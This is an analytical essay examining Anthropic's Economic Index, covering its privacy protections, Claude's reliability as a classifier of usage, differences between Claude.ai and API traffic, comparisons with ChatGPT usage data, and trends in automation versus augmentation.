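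The Economic Index would lose some detail if Anthropic switched. Suppose it allowed a total ε of 0.5 and published 20 tables, with each conversation counted once in each. The tables' ε values add up, so each table gets 0.025, and the noise on every count has a standard deviation of about 57. An email-sorting cluster with 2,300 records would be accurate to within a few percent, but a cell with 15 conversations would be meaningless. Tables that combine two attributes, such as task and pattern of collaboration, would lose the most detail because their cells are small. *SHIP* notes that earlier research has mostly dealt with one attribute at a time.

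These figures apply if Anthropic wants to hide the presence of a single record. Hiding all of one account's records would take much more noise, especially on the API, where one customer can contribute thousands of records.

### Permission to analyze the data

In January, Anthropic said its analysis was "consistent with our terms, policies, and contractual agreements", without quoting any of them. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier written that the privacy policy for consumers allows Anthropic to analyze aggregated and anonymized interactions to find patterns and trends. Anthropic adds on a help page about Clio that it may share such findings publicly.

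In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues excluded all API, Team and Enterprise customers from their published results. They ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only authorized staff could see the results. Nine months later, Appel and colleagues published the first figures on API use. Tamkin and colleagues also wrote that Clio did not support analysis by geography, but the Index now includes results for countries and US states. The January report doesn't mention whether Anthropic had to change any terms or contracts to allow these changes.

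Anthropic has agreed not to retain some organizations' data, and Clio excluded those organizations in 2024. If it still does, the API sample leaves out some of the customers with the most confidential work, perhaps including banks and hospitals.

It is less clear whether people who use a product built on the API have agreed to this kind of analysis. They have accepted the terms of, say, a language-learning app, and may not know that it uses Claude. Their agreement depends partly on what the app's maker told them, which Anthropic's statement doesn't cover.

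The privacy protections described here apply to research. For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum sizes or the audit, and a few authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations.

### Outside researchers

In a pilot in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford used Claude.ai conversations, and METR used Claude Code sessions.

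The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but they never saw the conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Anthropic then ran the studies on its own data, reviewed every cluster by hand, and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Under the agreements, Anthropic could object only on grounds of user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, or accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish their findings, even ones inconvenient for Anthropic.

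The Stanford group found that in nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, which fits loosely with the low share of directive use on Claude.ai in November. It also found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic had not asked about this in the January report, which shows one benefit of letting other people choose the questions.

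In the pilot, some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had distorted them. It also warned the researchers that if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. It told them not to cite Clio's published accuracy figures for questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions, because Tamkin and colleagues had tested only summaries of topics. The same caution applies to the January report's questions about success and autonomy, which also require Claude to make a judgment.

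Anthropic commissioned a lab at Imperial College London to audit the pilot's privacy. The auditors had two weeks, the cluster data and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider the attack they had demonstrated, in which an attacker plants conversations.

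The pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Outside researchers have now used Claude.ai data to study their own questions, but they still depend on Anthropic's published tables for the API.

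## The measures Claude was asked to produce

Appel and colleagues built five primitives from nine new classifiers. Anthropic produced the primitives by having Claude answer the same questions about every record in both samples.

| Primitive | Measure | What Claude judges | Answer | What it is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Human-only time | How long a competent professional would need without AI | Hours | How substantial the work is |
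| Task complexity | Time with AI | How long the user spent on the task with Claude | Minutes | How much time Claude saves, when set against human-only time |
| Task complexity | Multitasking | Whether the exchange contains one task or several | One or several | Whether one record bundles separate jobs |
| Human and AI skills | Human-only ability | Whether the user could have done the task without Claude | Yes or no | Whether Claude speeds up work or makes it possible |
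| Human and AI skills | Human education | Schooling needed to understand the prompt | Years | How skilled the request is |
| Human and AI skills | AI education | Schooling needed to understand Claude's response | Years | How skilled the answer is |
| Use case | Use case | What the exchange is for | Work, coursework or personal | Where effects on jobs are likely to come from |
| AI autonomy | AI autonomy | How much decision-making the task leaves to Claude | 1 to 5 | How fast automation might advance |
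| Task success | Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | Yes or no | Whether AI can take over the task, and at what cost |

Autonomy differs from the older label for automation. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole job, so the request counts as automation. But it leaves Claude few decisions, so autonomy is low.

The two time questions are lightly edited versions of those in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a November 2025 Anthropic research note by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. For the first, Claude estimates how many hours a "competent professional" would need, assuming they already have the skills, tools and background information. For the second, it estimates how many minutes the user spent typing messages, reading Claude's answers, thinking of questions and trying out the suggestions.

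Anthropic's definitions of some measures vary between documents. In the report, human-only ability measures whether the user could have managed without Claude, but in the Anthropic documentation it measures whether "a human" could. The two definitions can give different answers for a task like translating a contract into Japanese, which few users could do but some humans could. The documentation also describes human education as the schooling required for the task, while the report describes it as the schooling needed to understand the prompt. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic calls both education scores reading levels, which seems the most accurate description. For example, a ten-year-old can read an engineer's question "will this beam hold?", even though answering it takes a degree.

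### One exchange, labeled twice

Marta asked for an email about her late flour deliveries, and then for a shorter version. The second column below shows how Claude might label that conversation. The last two columns give plausible labels for the same exchange if she had used an email-writing app built on the API, and if the classifier saw only one message and one answer at a time.

| Measure | Whole conversation | API record 1: first draft | API record 2: shorter version |
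|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only time | 0.5 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Time with AI | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Multitasking | One task | One task | One task |
| Human-only ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human education | 10 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| AI education | 11 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| Use case | Work | Work | Work |
| AI autonomy | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Task success | Yes | Yes | Yes |

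Marta did the same work in both versions of the table, and every label is reasonable. Yet the average time a task takes a person without AI is half an hour in the first version and a quarter of an hour in the second. The average time with AI also halves, from six minutes to three, so the ratio between the two averages stays at five. The difference in record format may therefore affect ratios like this one less than it affects the durations.

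From labels like these, Anthropic publishes counts and percentages for the measures with fixed categories, and averages, medians and histograms for the numeric ones.

### How Anthropic tested the classifiers

Anthropic drafted several possible questions for concepts such as complexity, then tested how well Claude answered them. For Claude.ai, it compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had sent feedback on. For the API, it used a mix of internal and synthetic data. It reworded some of the questions that performed poorly and dropped others.

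For task success, Claude's answers to a simple question agreed with the human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one. Anthropic also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This substantially improved the two time estimates and the autonomy rating, so Anthropic kept it for those three measures. That makes sense, because estimating a duration means adding up several steps, while coursework is often recognizable at a glance.

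Appel and colleagues say that all nine classifiers are "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher score generally indicates more of what is being measured. If prompts for one task average 14 years of education and prompts for another average 10, the first task is probably more complex. But they warn that "none of the measures should be taken as exact or definitive". For instance, Claude may somewhat underestimate the education that many tasks need.

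Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index gives neither error rates for these tests nor the number of transcripts the researcher rated. The confidence intervals in the published data cover only sampling error, not mistakes in Claude's scoring. If education scores had a standard deviation of 3 years, the average of a million records would have a margin of error of about 0.006 years, even if Claude had scored every record a full year too low.

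An agreement rate alone would not have been enough either. Claude found more than one task in only 9% of Claude.ai conversations, so a classifier that always answered "one task" would agree with Claude's labels 91% of the time.

Appel and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic's researcher rated the transcripts before seeing Claude's answers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) shows why it would help to know, although its results concern O*NET labels and not the primitives. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic used as its classifier in January, matched software tools for AI agents to O*NET tasks. The 14 human validators agreed with Claude on 74% of individual tools and 78% of servers, which are bundles of tools. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those results became 0.57 and 0.32. The study contrasts its approach with earlier checks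 in which people saw the model's choice and judged whether it was acceptable, which is an easier test to pass.

### Checks against outside data

Anthropic has tested the time estimates more thoroughly than the other measures. The web version of its November note, *Estimating productivity gains*, reports that Claude gave similar answers when the question was reworded. Across 1,800 conversations, the estimates from different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. These correlations measure consistency, so the estimates could still be systematically wrong.

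The harder test used 1,000 software jobs from open-source projects. For each job, developers had recorded an estimate and the time they actually spent. Claude saw only the job's title and description.

| Who estimated | Correlation of rankings with actual times | Correlation on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

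Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for ranking jobs by how long they took. The gap is wider on the log scale, where squaring the correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for about 21%. Claude also had the harder task, because the developers knew the code.

Claude's estimates were too long for short jobs and too short for long ones. If it does the same in the Index, the real difference in task length between the channels could be larger than reported, which would work against the effect of splitting up Marta's conversation.

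The test also differed from Claude's task in the Index. In the Index, Claude reads a finished exchange and reasons before it answers, while in the test it read a short description and had to reply with only a number. The test also did not cover the minutes that users spend with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate the estimates it makes from conversations.

The closest independent test is METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). It covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. On the 34 transcripts that also had human estimates, GPT-5's were on average within a factor of two or three of them, with a log-scale correlation of 0.83. This is higher than Claude's 0.46, but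 the two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5 could see the code changes and METR compared its answers with people's estimates instead of recorded times.

In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human one. One of several reasons METR gives is that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user quit without complaining. METR did not separately check how well the model distinguished success from failure. METR measured the time people spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the user had typed something, rather than using a model's estimate. Anthropic could try something similar with Claude.ai conversations if it has kept the message times.

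To check the human education scores for prompts, Appel and colleagues averaged them over the tasks in each occupation and compared the average with the share of people in that occupation who had at least a bachelor's degree, using US survey data from 2022 and 2023. The two rose together. This is useful evidence because the survey data don't depend on Claude. But the chart groups occupations into 20 bins and plots only the averages, which hides how far individual occupations differ from the trend. Appel and colleagues don't report the check separately for each channel.

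They also argue that the measures relate to one another in sensible ways. For example, prompts about software development scored 13.8 years of education, compared with 9.1 for prompts about managing one's personal life. Claude judged that users could have handled 82% of the software requests alone and 96% of the personal ones. Autonomy was about 3.5 for both, but in June it differed across outputs much as one would expect, with calculations and translations near the bottom and games and websites near the top.

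One model produced all nine measures, which weakens this argument. If Claude assumes that long tasks are hard and is less likely to rate them successful, the data will show success falling with task length even if Claude completed long tasks as often as short ones. The close match between the education scores of prompts and responses has a similar weakness, since Claude's impression of one could affect its rating of the other. Agreement with an outside benchmark, like the survey of workers' education, is better evidence than agreement among the measures.

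Most of the conversations in the sample also ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the model was often assessing whether its own responses had succeeded. A gap in its knowledge that caused a wrong answer could easily cause it to rate that answer as correct.

### A new classifier with each edition

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to classify the data for the March 2025 edition, Sonnet 4 for the September 2025 edition and Sonnet 4.5 for the January 2026 edition. In September, Anthropic said that changing models "complicates direct comparison". In January, it said that different models can label the same material differently but that the effects tend to be modest.

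The primitives were new in January, so the change of model mainly affects the older measures. Directive use on Claude.ai fell from 39% of conversations in August to 32% in November. Some of that fall could come from Sonnet 4.5 classifying directive and collaborative use differently. Even an effect that is modest overall could be a noticeable part of a 7-point change. If Anthropic ran both models on the same few thousand August conversations and published both sets of results, readers could subtract the difference.

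A statistically significant change in scores can come from the classifier rather than the prompts. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported a statistically significant drop since November in the average education score for prompts on Claude.ai, from 12.2 years to 11.9. With samples this large, almost any difference is significant, including one caused by a classifier scoring the same text slightly lower.

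The change of model matters much less within the November data, because Anthropic names only Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. But the same model may still make different mistakes in the two channels.

### Reading a conversation and reading a fragment

A directionally accurate measure is enough to compare tasks within one channel. Comparing the two channels also requires Claude to make the same kinds of errors at the same rates in both, which is doubtful because it reads whole conversations in one and often only fragments in the other.

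Task success is a good example. Let π be the true share of records in which Claude completed the task. Let *a* be the chance that the classifier labels a real success as a success, and *b* the chance that it labels a real failure as one. The measured success rate is then

*m* = π*a* + (1 − π)*b* = *b* + π(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is greater than *b*, the measured rate rises with the true rate. Within a channel, tasks that Claude handles better will therefore score higher, provided that *a* and *b* don't vary much from task to task. But the measured rate also depends on *a* and *b*, which can differ between channels. The table below uses invented error rates and assumes that Claude does equally well in both channels.

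| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (π) | 65% | 65% |
| Real successes labeled as successes (*a*) | 90% | 65% |
| Real failures labeled as successes (*b*) | 25% | 20% |
| Measured success rate (*m*) | 67% | 49% |

The measured rates in the last row match those Anthropic reports, so classifier errors could in principle account for the whole gap. That seems unlikely, because Claude would have to miss about a third of the real successes on the API. Anthropic suggests that people in a conversation can correct Claude until it gets the task right, which is plausible and probably explains part of the gap. Without published error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much.

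It is unclear whether fragments bias the success label up or down. When a coding tool uses Claude to fix a login page, one of the records may contain only Claude's decision to open a file. A classifier could reasonably label that task incomplete, even if the login page works later. A fragment can also hide failure. METR told its model to treat "looks good" as a sign of success and "try again" as a sign of failure. In a Claude.ai conversation, the classifier can see such replies to every answer except the last, but an API record never includes the reply to Claude's answer.

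A single API record shows far less than a whole session does, and even METR's model, which read condensed versions of whole sessions, missed cases where a user started a new session to retry something that had failed.

Some of the other measures have problems of their own on the API:

- **Time with AI** assumes a person who types and reads. When a program sends Claude an email to sort, nobody does either, so the honest answer is zero minutes. Claude probably imagines a user and estimates how long that person would have taken. The API average of 5 minutes must therefore describe some people who didn't exist, unless Anthropic's edits to the question dealt with this.
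- **Human education** may reflect whoever wrote the software. If the classifier sees a developer's standing instructions or an attached contract, it may score the reading level of those and not of anything the user wrote.
- **Use case** can depend on whose purpose counts. Correcting a learner's Spanish is study for the learner and business for the company that runs the app.
- **Human-only ability** looks different one email at a time. Anyone in the office could sort a single email, but perhaps nobody there has time to sort 5,000 a day.

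The autonomy measure is probably less affected, because Claude can often judge from the request alone how much it has to decide. Translating a paragraph, for example, leaves little room for choice in either channel.

Anthropic could measure much of this bias with data it already has. It could take a sample of Claude.ai conversations, split each one into single prompts and answers, and run the nine classifiers on both the pieces and the whole conversations. The people, the tasks and Claude's answers would stay the same, so any difference in the results would come from the splitting. If the success rate fell from 67% to 60%, for instance, the format of the records could account for about 7 of the 18 points between the channels. Appel and colleagues don't report such a test. The test would not show how well Claude labels requests that no person wrote. To measure that, Anthropic would need people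 to rate real API records from customers willing to share them.

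## What each channel is used for

A single request often shows whether someone is fixing software or writing a history essay, so the API's short format should affect Claude's labels for a record's purpose and subject less than its labels for success. The table gives the shares Anthropic reported for November 2025, with the last row calculated by subtraction.

| Share of use | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
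| Purpose: work | 74% | 46% |
| Purpose: anything else | 26% | 54% |
| Occupation: Computer and Mathematical | 52% | 36% |
| Occupation: Office and Administrative Support | 15% | 8% |
| Occupation: Educational Instruction and Library | 4% | 16% |
| Occupation: Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports and Media | 6% | 11% |
| Occupation: the other 18 groups | 23% | 29% |

Personal use made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework 19%, so 54% were not for work. Claude.ai had more use than the API in occupational groups such as Community and Social Service and Healthcare Practitioners, where people often want advice on personal matters.

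The occupation Claude matches to a request is a poor guide to the request's purpose. Coursework made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, but only about 15% of conversations were matched to the education group, so at least 4% were coursework that Claude matched to another occupation, as it might with a student's programming assignment. Coding requests are not always for work, either. Appel and colleagues report that in one Claude.ai cluster of 147,984 conversations about developing and debugging software, Claude labeled only 64% as work. The rest were presumably mostly homework and hobby projects.

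### Two sets of occupation shares

The January report gives two pairs of figures for Computer and Mathematical tasks, and the table uses the higher pair, 52% and 36%. The lower pair, 46% and 34%, comes from a different chapter, which probably calculates shares of all records rather than only the classified ones. If so, every group's share within a channel should be lower in that chapter by the same proportion.

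A rough comparison of four pairs of figures suggests that the chapters calculated their percentages from different totals. On the API, coding is 52% in one chapter and 46% in another, and office work is 15% and 13%, so the second figures are 88% and 87% of the first. On Claude.ai, coding is 36% and 34% and education is 16% and 15%, so both second figures are 94% of the first. Different totals would change all the groups on a channel by about the same proportion. If the chapters had used different versions of the occupational codes, some groups would probably have grown while others shrank.

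The test is fairly weak because Anthropic rounds its figures, so the ratio for office work could be anywhere from 81% to 93%. The explanation also remains an inference, especially for the API, because Anthropic's documentation defines the occupational share only for the Claude.ai file. Anyone with the data files could check the explanation by adding up the unclassified records, which should come to about 12% of the API sample and 6% of the Claude.ai sample if it is right.

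The higher figures are accurate for all use only if the unclassified records resemble the classified ones. If none of the unclassified API records were coding and all of the unclassified Claude.ai conversations were, coding would be 46% of API use and 40% of Claude.ai use. At the opposite extreme, it would be 58% and 34%. Coding makes up a larger share of API use in both cases, but the gap could be anywhere from 6 to 24 percentage points. That range doesn't account for the many records that one coding session can produce. Combining the API figure from one chapter with the Claude.ai figure from the other gives an 18-point gap that neither chapter supports.

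### Comparing work with work

More than half of Claude.ai conversations are not work, so tasks that people do mainly at work have a low share there. A fairer comparison of businesses and consumers would look only at the work in each channel, which can be roughly estimated from the published shares.

Office and administrative tasks made up about 7.5% of Claude.ai conversations and 13% of API records. But only 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, compared with 74% of API records. If all the office tasks were work, they made up about 16% of the work on Claude.ai and 18% of the work on the API. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because some office tasks on Claude.ai must be personal, such as a letter to a landlord. Still, most of the difference between the overall shares seems to come from the students and private users on Claude.ai, rather than from businesses preferring the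 API for office work.

The result for coding is less clear. If 64% of all coding on Claude.ai was work, as in the software cluster, then coding made up about 47% of the work there. On the API, that share could have been as high as 62% if all the coding was work. The API's lead would disappear if less than about three-quarters of its coding was work. That seems unlikely for a product that developers pay for by the token, though hobbyists also write software through the API.

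Anthropic's data files include the split by purpose for each O*NET task in both channels, so researchers could replace these estimates with actual counts. They would still have to account for the small groups that Anthropic withholds.

### A few common tasks and thousands of rare ones

The ten most common tasks made up 32% of API records and 24% of Claude.ai conversations. Half of that 8-point difference comes from one task, correcting errors in software, which was about 10% of API records and 6% of Claude.ai conversations. The other nine tasks averaged 2.4% each on the API and 2.0% on Claude.ai, so apart from debugging, use is about equally concentrated in the top tasks on both channels.

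Anthropic found more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai. Those outside the top ten averaged at most about 250 conversations each in a sample of one million. Some of this variety comes from near-duplicate tasks in O*NET, but much of it must be real.

The top ten tasks' share of API records had grown from 28% in August, which Anthropic took as a sign that the most valuable uses "continue to generate outsized economic value". The number of records is weak evidence for this, because a task's share would also rise if coding tools began to make more calls for each job or if one large customer sent more requests. Anthropic's cost data would be better evidence, because they show what customers pay for each kind of task.

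The API's office work is spread across many small request clusters. Anthropic lists sales emails (0.47% of traffic), analyzing emails and drafting replies (0.28%), invoice systems (0.24%), email sorting (0.23%), and managing calendars and appointments (0.16%). These five clusters make up about 1.4% of API records, compared with 13% for the whole office group, so most of the group must consist of other uses.

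The coding share on the API may include a good deal of back-office automation. A firm that sends Claude its invoices to read would probably count toward office work, while one that asks Claude to write a program that reads invoices would probably count toward software development, although both are automating the same job.

### Who was using Claude.ai by February

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. That leaves 46% for work, the same as in November.

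School holidays explain only part of the 7-percentage-point fall in coursework. According to Anthropic, coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where school was in session. If it had fallen by 5 points everywhere, the overall drop would have been only about 2 points smaller.

New users probably account for much of the rest. The sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many people who had never used Claude. Anthropic noticed more questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. It also found that 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

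These changes also made Claude.ai use less concentrated. The top ten tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, while their share on the API barely changed.

### Did coding move to the API?

Anthropic describes coding as migrating from Claude.ai to the API. Between August and November 2025, the share of use for Computer and Mathematical tasks rose from 44% to 46% on the API and fell from 36% (Appel and colleagues, September edition) to 34% on Claude.ai. Anthropic reported that by February the share had risen 14% on the API and fallen 18% on Claude.ai since August. These must be relative changes, since a fall of 18 percentage points would have left Claude.ai at about 18%. Applying them to the August figures gives about 50% on the API and 30% on Claude.ai.

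Yet Anthropic also gives 35% as the February figure for Claude.ai, which looks like a small rise since November. The apparent rise is probably due to a change in occupational codes, since Anthropic notes that the 35% uses the 2019 version and earlier editions used the 2010 version. If an 18% fall ended at 35%, the August share under the new codes would have been about 43%, not 36%. The change in codes, perhaps together with a different total, would explain that gap. The 35% is therefore not comparable with figures from earlier editions.

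Even with consistent classification, these shares cannot show that anyone moved. Suppose 430 of 1,000 Claude.ai conversations in August were about coding. If new users then added 230 conversations about recipes and football, coding's share would fall from 43% to 35% even if no programmers left. On the API, coding's share could have risen because each coding job used more calls.

New personal users can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would also have reduced the share of work, which stayed at 46% between November and February. Either other kinds of work grew as coding shrank, or much of the coding that disappeared was homework and hobby projects. Management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai conversations, which is some evidence for the first possibility.

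Many programmers probably moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, because it can edit their files directly, which saves copying code into a chat window and back. Anthropic could find out how many by checking whether accounts that used Claude.ai for coding in August were using Claude Code in February.

### The wages attached to each task

Anthropic also tracks the "value" of tasks, which it defines as the average hourly wage of the US workers who do them. For example, only food science technicians perform the O*NET task of computing a product's moisture or salt content, so its value is their average wage of $26.15 an hour. If several occupations share a task, Anthropic averages their wages, giving more weight to occupations that have more workers or whose workers spend more time on the task.

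By February, the average wage associated with tasks on Claude.ai had fallen from $49.3 to $47.9. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to an increase in simple factual questions and to coding shifting to the API. The API's average had risen to $50.7 by February, according to *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, an account of the March edition in the trade publication PPC Land. The article gives the average US wage as $37.3.

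The two channels are therefore only about 6% apart, and both are well above the average for the economy. The figures are a poor measure of what Claude's answers are worth, because a request to correct one line of code is assigned the same developer's wage as a request to rebuild a whole program. Software jobs also pay well, so the average rises and falls with the share of coding requests.

Anthropic also looked for API tasks that had at least doubled since November. It highlights sales and outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. To qualify, a task needed only 300 records in the February data, or 0.03% of a sample of one million. A few customers could cause an increase from 150 records to 300, which would be enough. These two uses may well be growing quickly, but they could still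 be a very small part of API traffic.

### Newer data on chats and the API

Anthropic reported in the June 2026 edition that personal use of the API rises at weekends, as it does in Claude's chat products, but from a lower level. This could mean that people use API-based apps more in their free time, or only that businesses send fewer requests then. Either way, some API traffic follows people's working week, so it probably does not all come from programs running around the clock.

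For that edition, Anthropic also had Claude label what each chat or Cowork conversation produced. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, roughly half the share that Claude matched to computing tasks on Claude.ai in November. The two figures cover different periods and products, but part of the gap is probably because many conversations about software produce an explanation or advice instead of code.

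What conversations produced also varied with their purpose. Documents and reports were 20% of what work conversations produced, and email drafts were 7%. Only 6% of personal conversations produced a document, while 25% produced explanations and 22% recommendations. Some kinds of output were split about evenly between the two purposes, such as translations, which were 42% work and 44% personal. Claude has little information for labeling the purpose of a translation request that comes without context, which could matter more on the API.

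### How ChatGPT compares

OpenAI publishes similar data about ChatGPT, but it mostly counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations on Claude.ai. OpenAI's main study of consumer use, published in 2025 by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covered 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the findings. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3%, writing for 28.1% and information-seeking for 21.3%. Everything else, including programming, made up about 22%, whereas computing tasks alone made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations. The HBS AI Institute, whose associate David Deming co-wrote the study, contrasts the ChatGPT result with the news coverage of AI coding tools.

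Work made up 27% of the ChatGPT messages, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. The gap is unlikely to come from counting messages in one case and conversations in the other. If 46% of ChatGPT conversations had also been work, non-work conversations would have needed to average 2.3 times as many messages as work conversations to bring work down to 27% of messages. A more likely explanation is that ChatGPT has a broader public and Claude attracts people who write software.

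*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a newer study that shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It counts conversations, as Anthropic does, and sorts them into the same three purposes as the Economic Index. Personal use ranged from 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. Work made up 18.5% of conversations in India, which the study attributes to a younger sample with more students.

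In Brazil, about 80% of the ChatGPT conversations in the study were not for work, yet Anthropic names Brazil among the places where work makes up the largest share of Claude.ai use. The study's sample may not represent all Brazilian users, but the difference is large enough to suggest that consumer use varies greatly from one company to another.

Consumer use of ChatGPT has also become less work-related. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, in OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the balance of work and non-work messages continued to follow past trends in the first quarter of 2026. The work share may be falling because work is moving to products these figures leave out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September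 2026, covers only the plans that individuals manage and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says this probably underrepresents business and technical use. The Claude.ai sample also leaves out business plans, so it probably has a similar bias.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that even on the same individual plans, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. The larger share of work on the API could similarly explain some of the contrast between Claude's channels.

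The Claude samples don't allow a comparison of chat and more automated tools among business customers alone, but OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* comes closer. It draws on more than 10 million messages, all from organizations. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and operating computer systems together made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. This resembles the difference between Claude.ai and the API, which suggests that Claude's channels would still differ if both samples contained only businesses. The comparison is imperfect, because the employees who use agents may not be the ones who use chat, and agents are only one use of an API.

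People's jobs influence what they ask for but don't determine it. OpenAI reported that in business use of ChatGPT, almost half the messages from software and data science teams concerned coding. Coding also accounted for almost 60% of the messages that design teams sent to agents.

The choice of unit can change the results considerably. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. If the average Codex message led to ten times as much text as the average ChatGPT message, Codex would account for only 15% of messages. An OpenAI working paper described by TechInformed counts users instead. It covers organizations in which more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing at least once in a week, and nearly half did technical digital work. One person can count toward both, so these percentages can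 total more than 100%, unlike the shares in the Economic Index.

None of these figures covers what customers use OpenAI's API for. *Enterprise signals* ranks industries by how intensively they use the API, with professional, scientific and technical services first. It does not break requests down by task, so it cannot show whether coding makes up as large a share of OpenAI's API traffic as it does of Claude's.

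## Delegation: automation, augmentation and autonomy

Two people can bring Claude the same task and delegate very different amounts of it. One might paste in a cover letter and ask for a better version, while another goes through hers line by line with Claude, accepting some suggestions and rejecting others. Both conversations count toward the same O*NET task, so Anthropic also records how the person and Claude divided the work.

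### Five ways of working with Claude

Since the first edition, Claude has sorted exchanges into five patterns, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.

| Pattern | What happens | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task, then gives corrections as needed | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | Automation |
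| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on something together over several rounds | A student and Claude rework her introduction, each proposing changes | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | "Why does bread need salt?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | "Does the argument in my essay hold together?" | Augmentation |

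Feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation, but the two are hard to tell apart. Marta, the bakery owner, asked for a complaint to her supplier and then for a shorter version. That closely resembles Anthropic's email example in the June 2026 edition, so her conversation should count as automation. But she also added a new detail about her lost orders, so Claude could reasonably classify the conversation as task iteration.

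In November, 3.0% of Claude.ai conversations fit none of the patterns. On the API, Appel and colleagues found 77% automation and 12% augmentation in August, which leaves 11% that fit none. Anthropic was using the patterns on chats before it had any API data, and they seem to suit chats better.

### Why augmentation regained its lead on Claude.ai

| Sample | Claude.ai: automation | Claude.ai: augmentation | API: automation |
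|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | No data |
| March 2025 | 42% | 55% | No data |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |

The February percentages for Claude.ai come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an unofficial summary of the March edition. All other percentages come from Anthropic.

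When automation became more common than augmentation in August, Anthropic thought that better models and more experienced users might be the cause. Three months later augmentation was more common again. Anthropic suggests that new features had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. By then Claude could create files and remember earlier conversations, and users could customize its workflows with a feature called Skills.

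The evidence for this is mostly timing. The features could also have had the opposite effect, since someone who can get a finished spreadsheet from one request has less reason to keep talking. Comparing conversations that used the features with similar ones that didn't would be a better test.

The shift toward augmentation appeared across many kinds of work, so an increase in students or writers does not fully explain it. Back-and-forth increased within both augmentation and automation. Task iteration accounted for most of the growth in augmentation. Directive use fell by 7 percentage points but automation as a whole fell by only 4, so feedback loops, the other kind of automation, must have grown from about 10% to 13% of conversations.

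This could have happened because people started working more closely with Claude, or because the new classifier, Sonnet 4.5, detected back-and-forth more readily than the old one. The API's automation share barely moved after the same change of classifier, but this is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because a single request and answer contains little back-and-forth for either model to detect.

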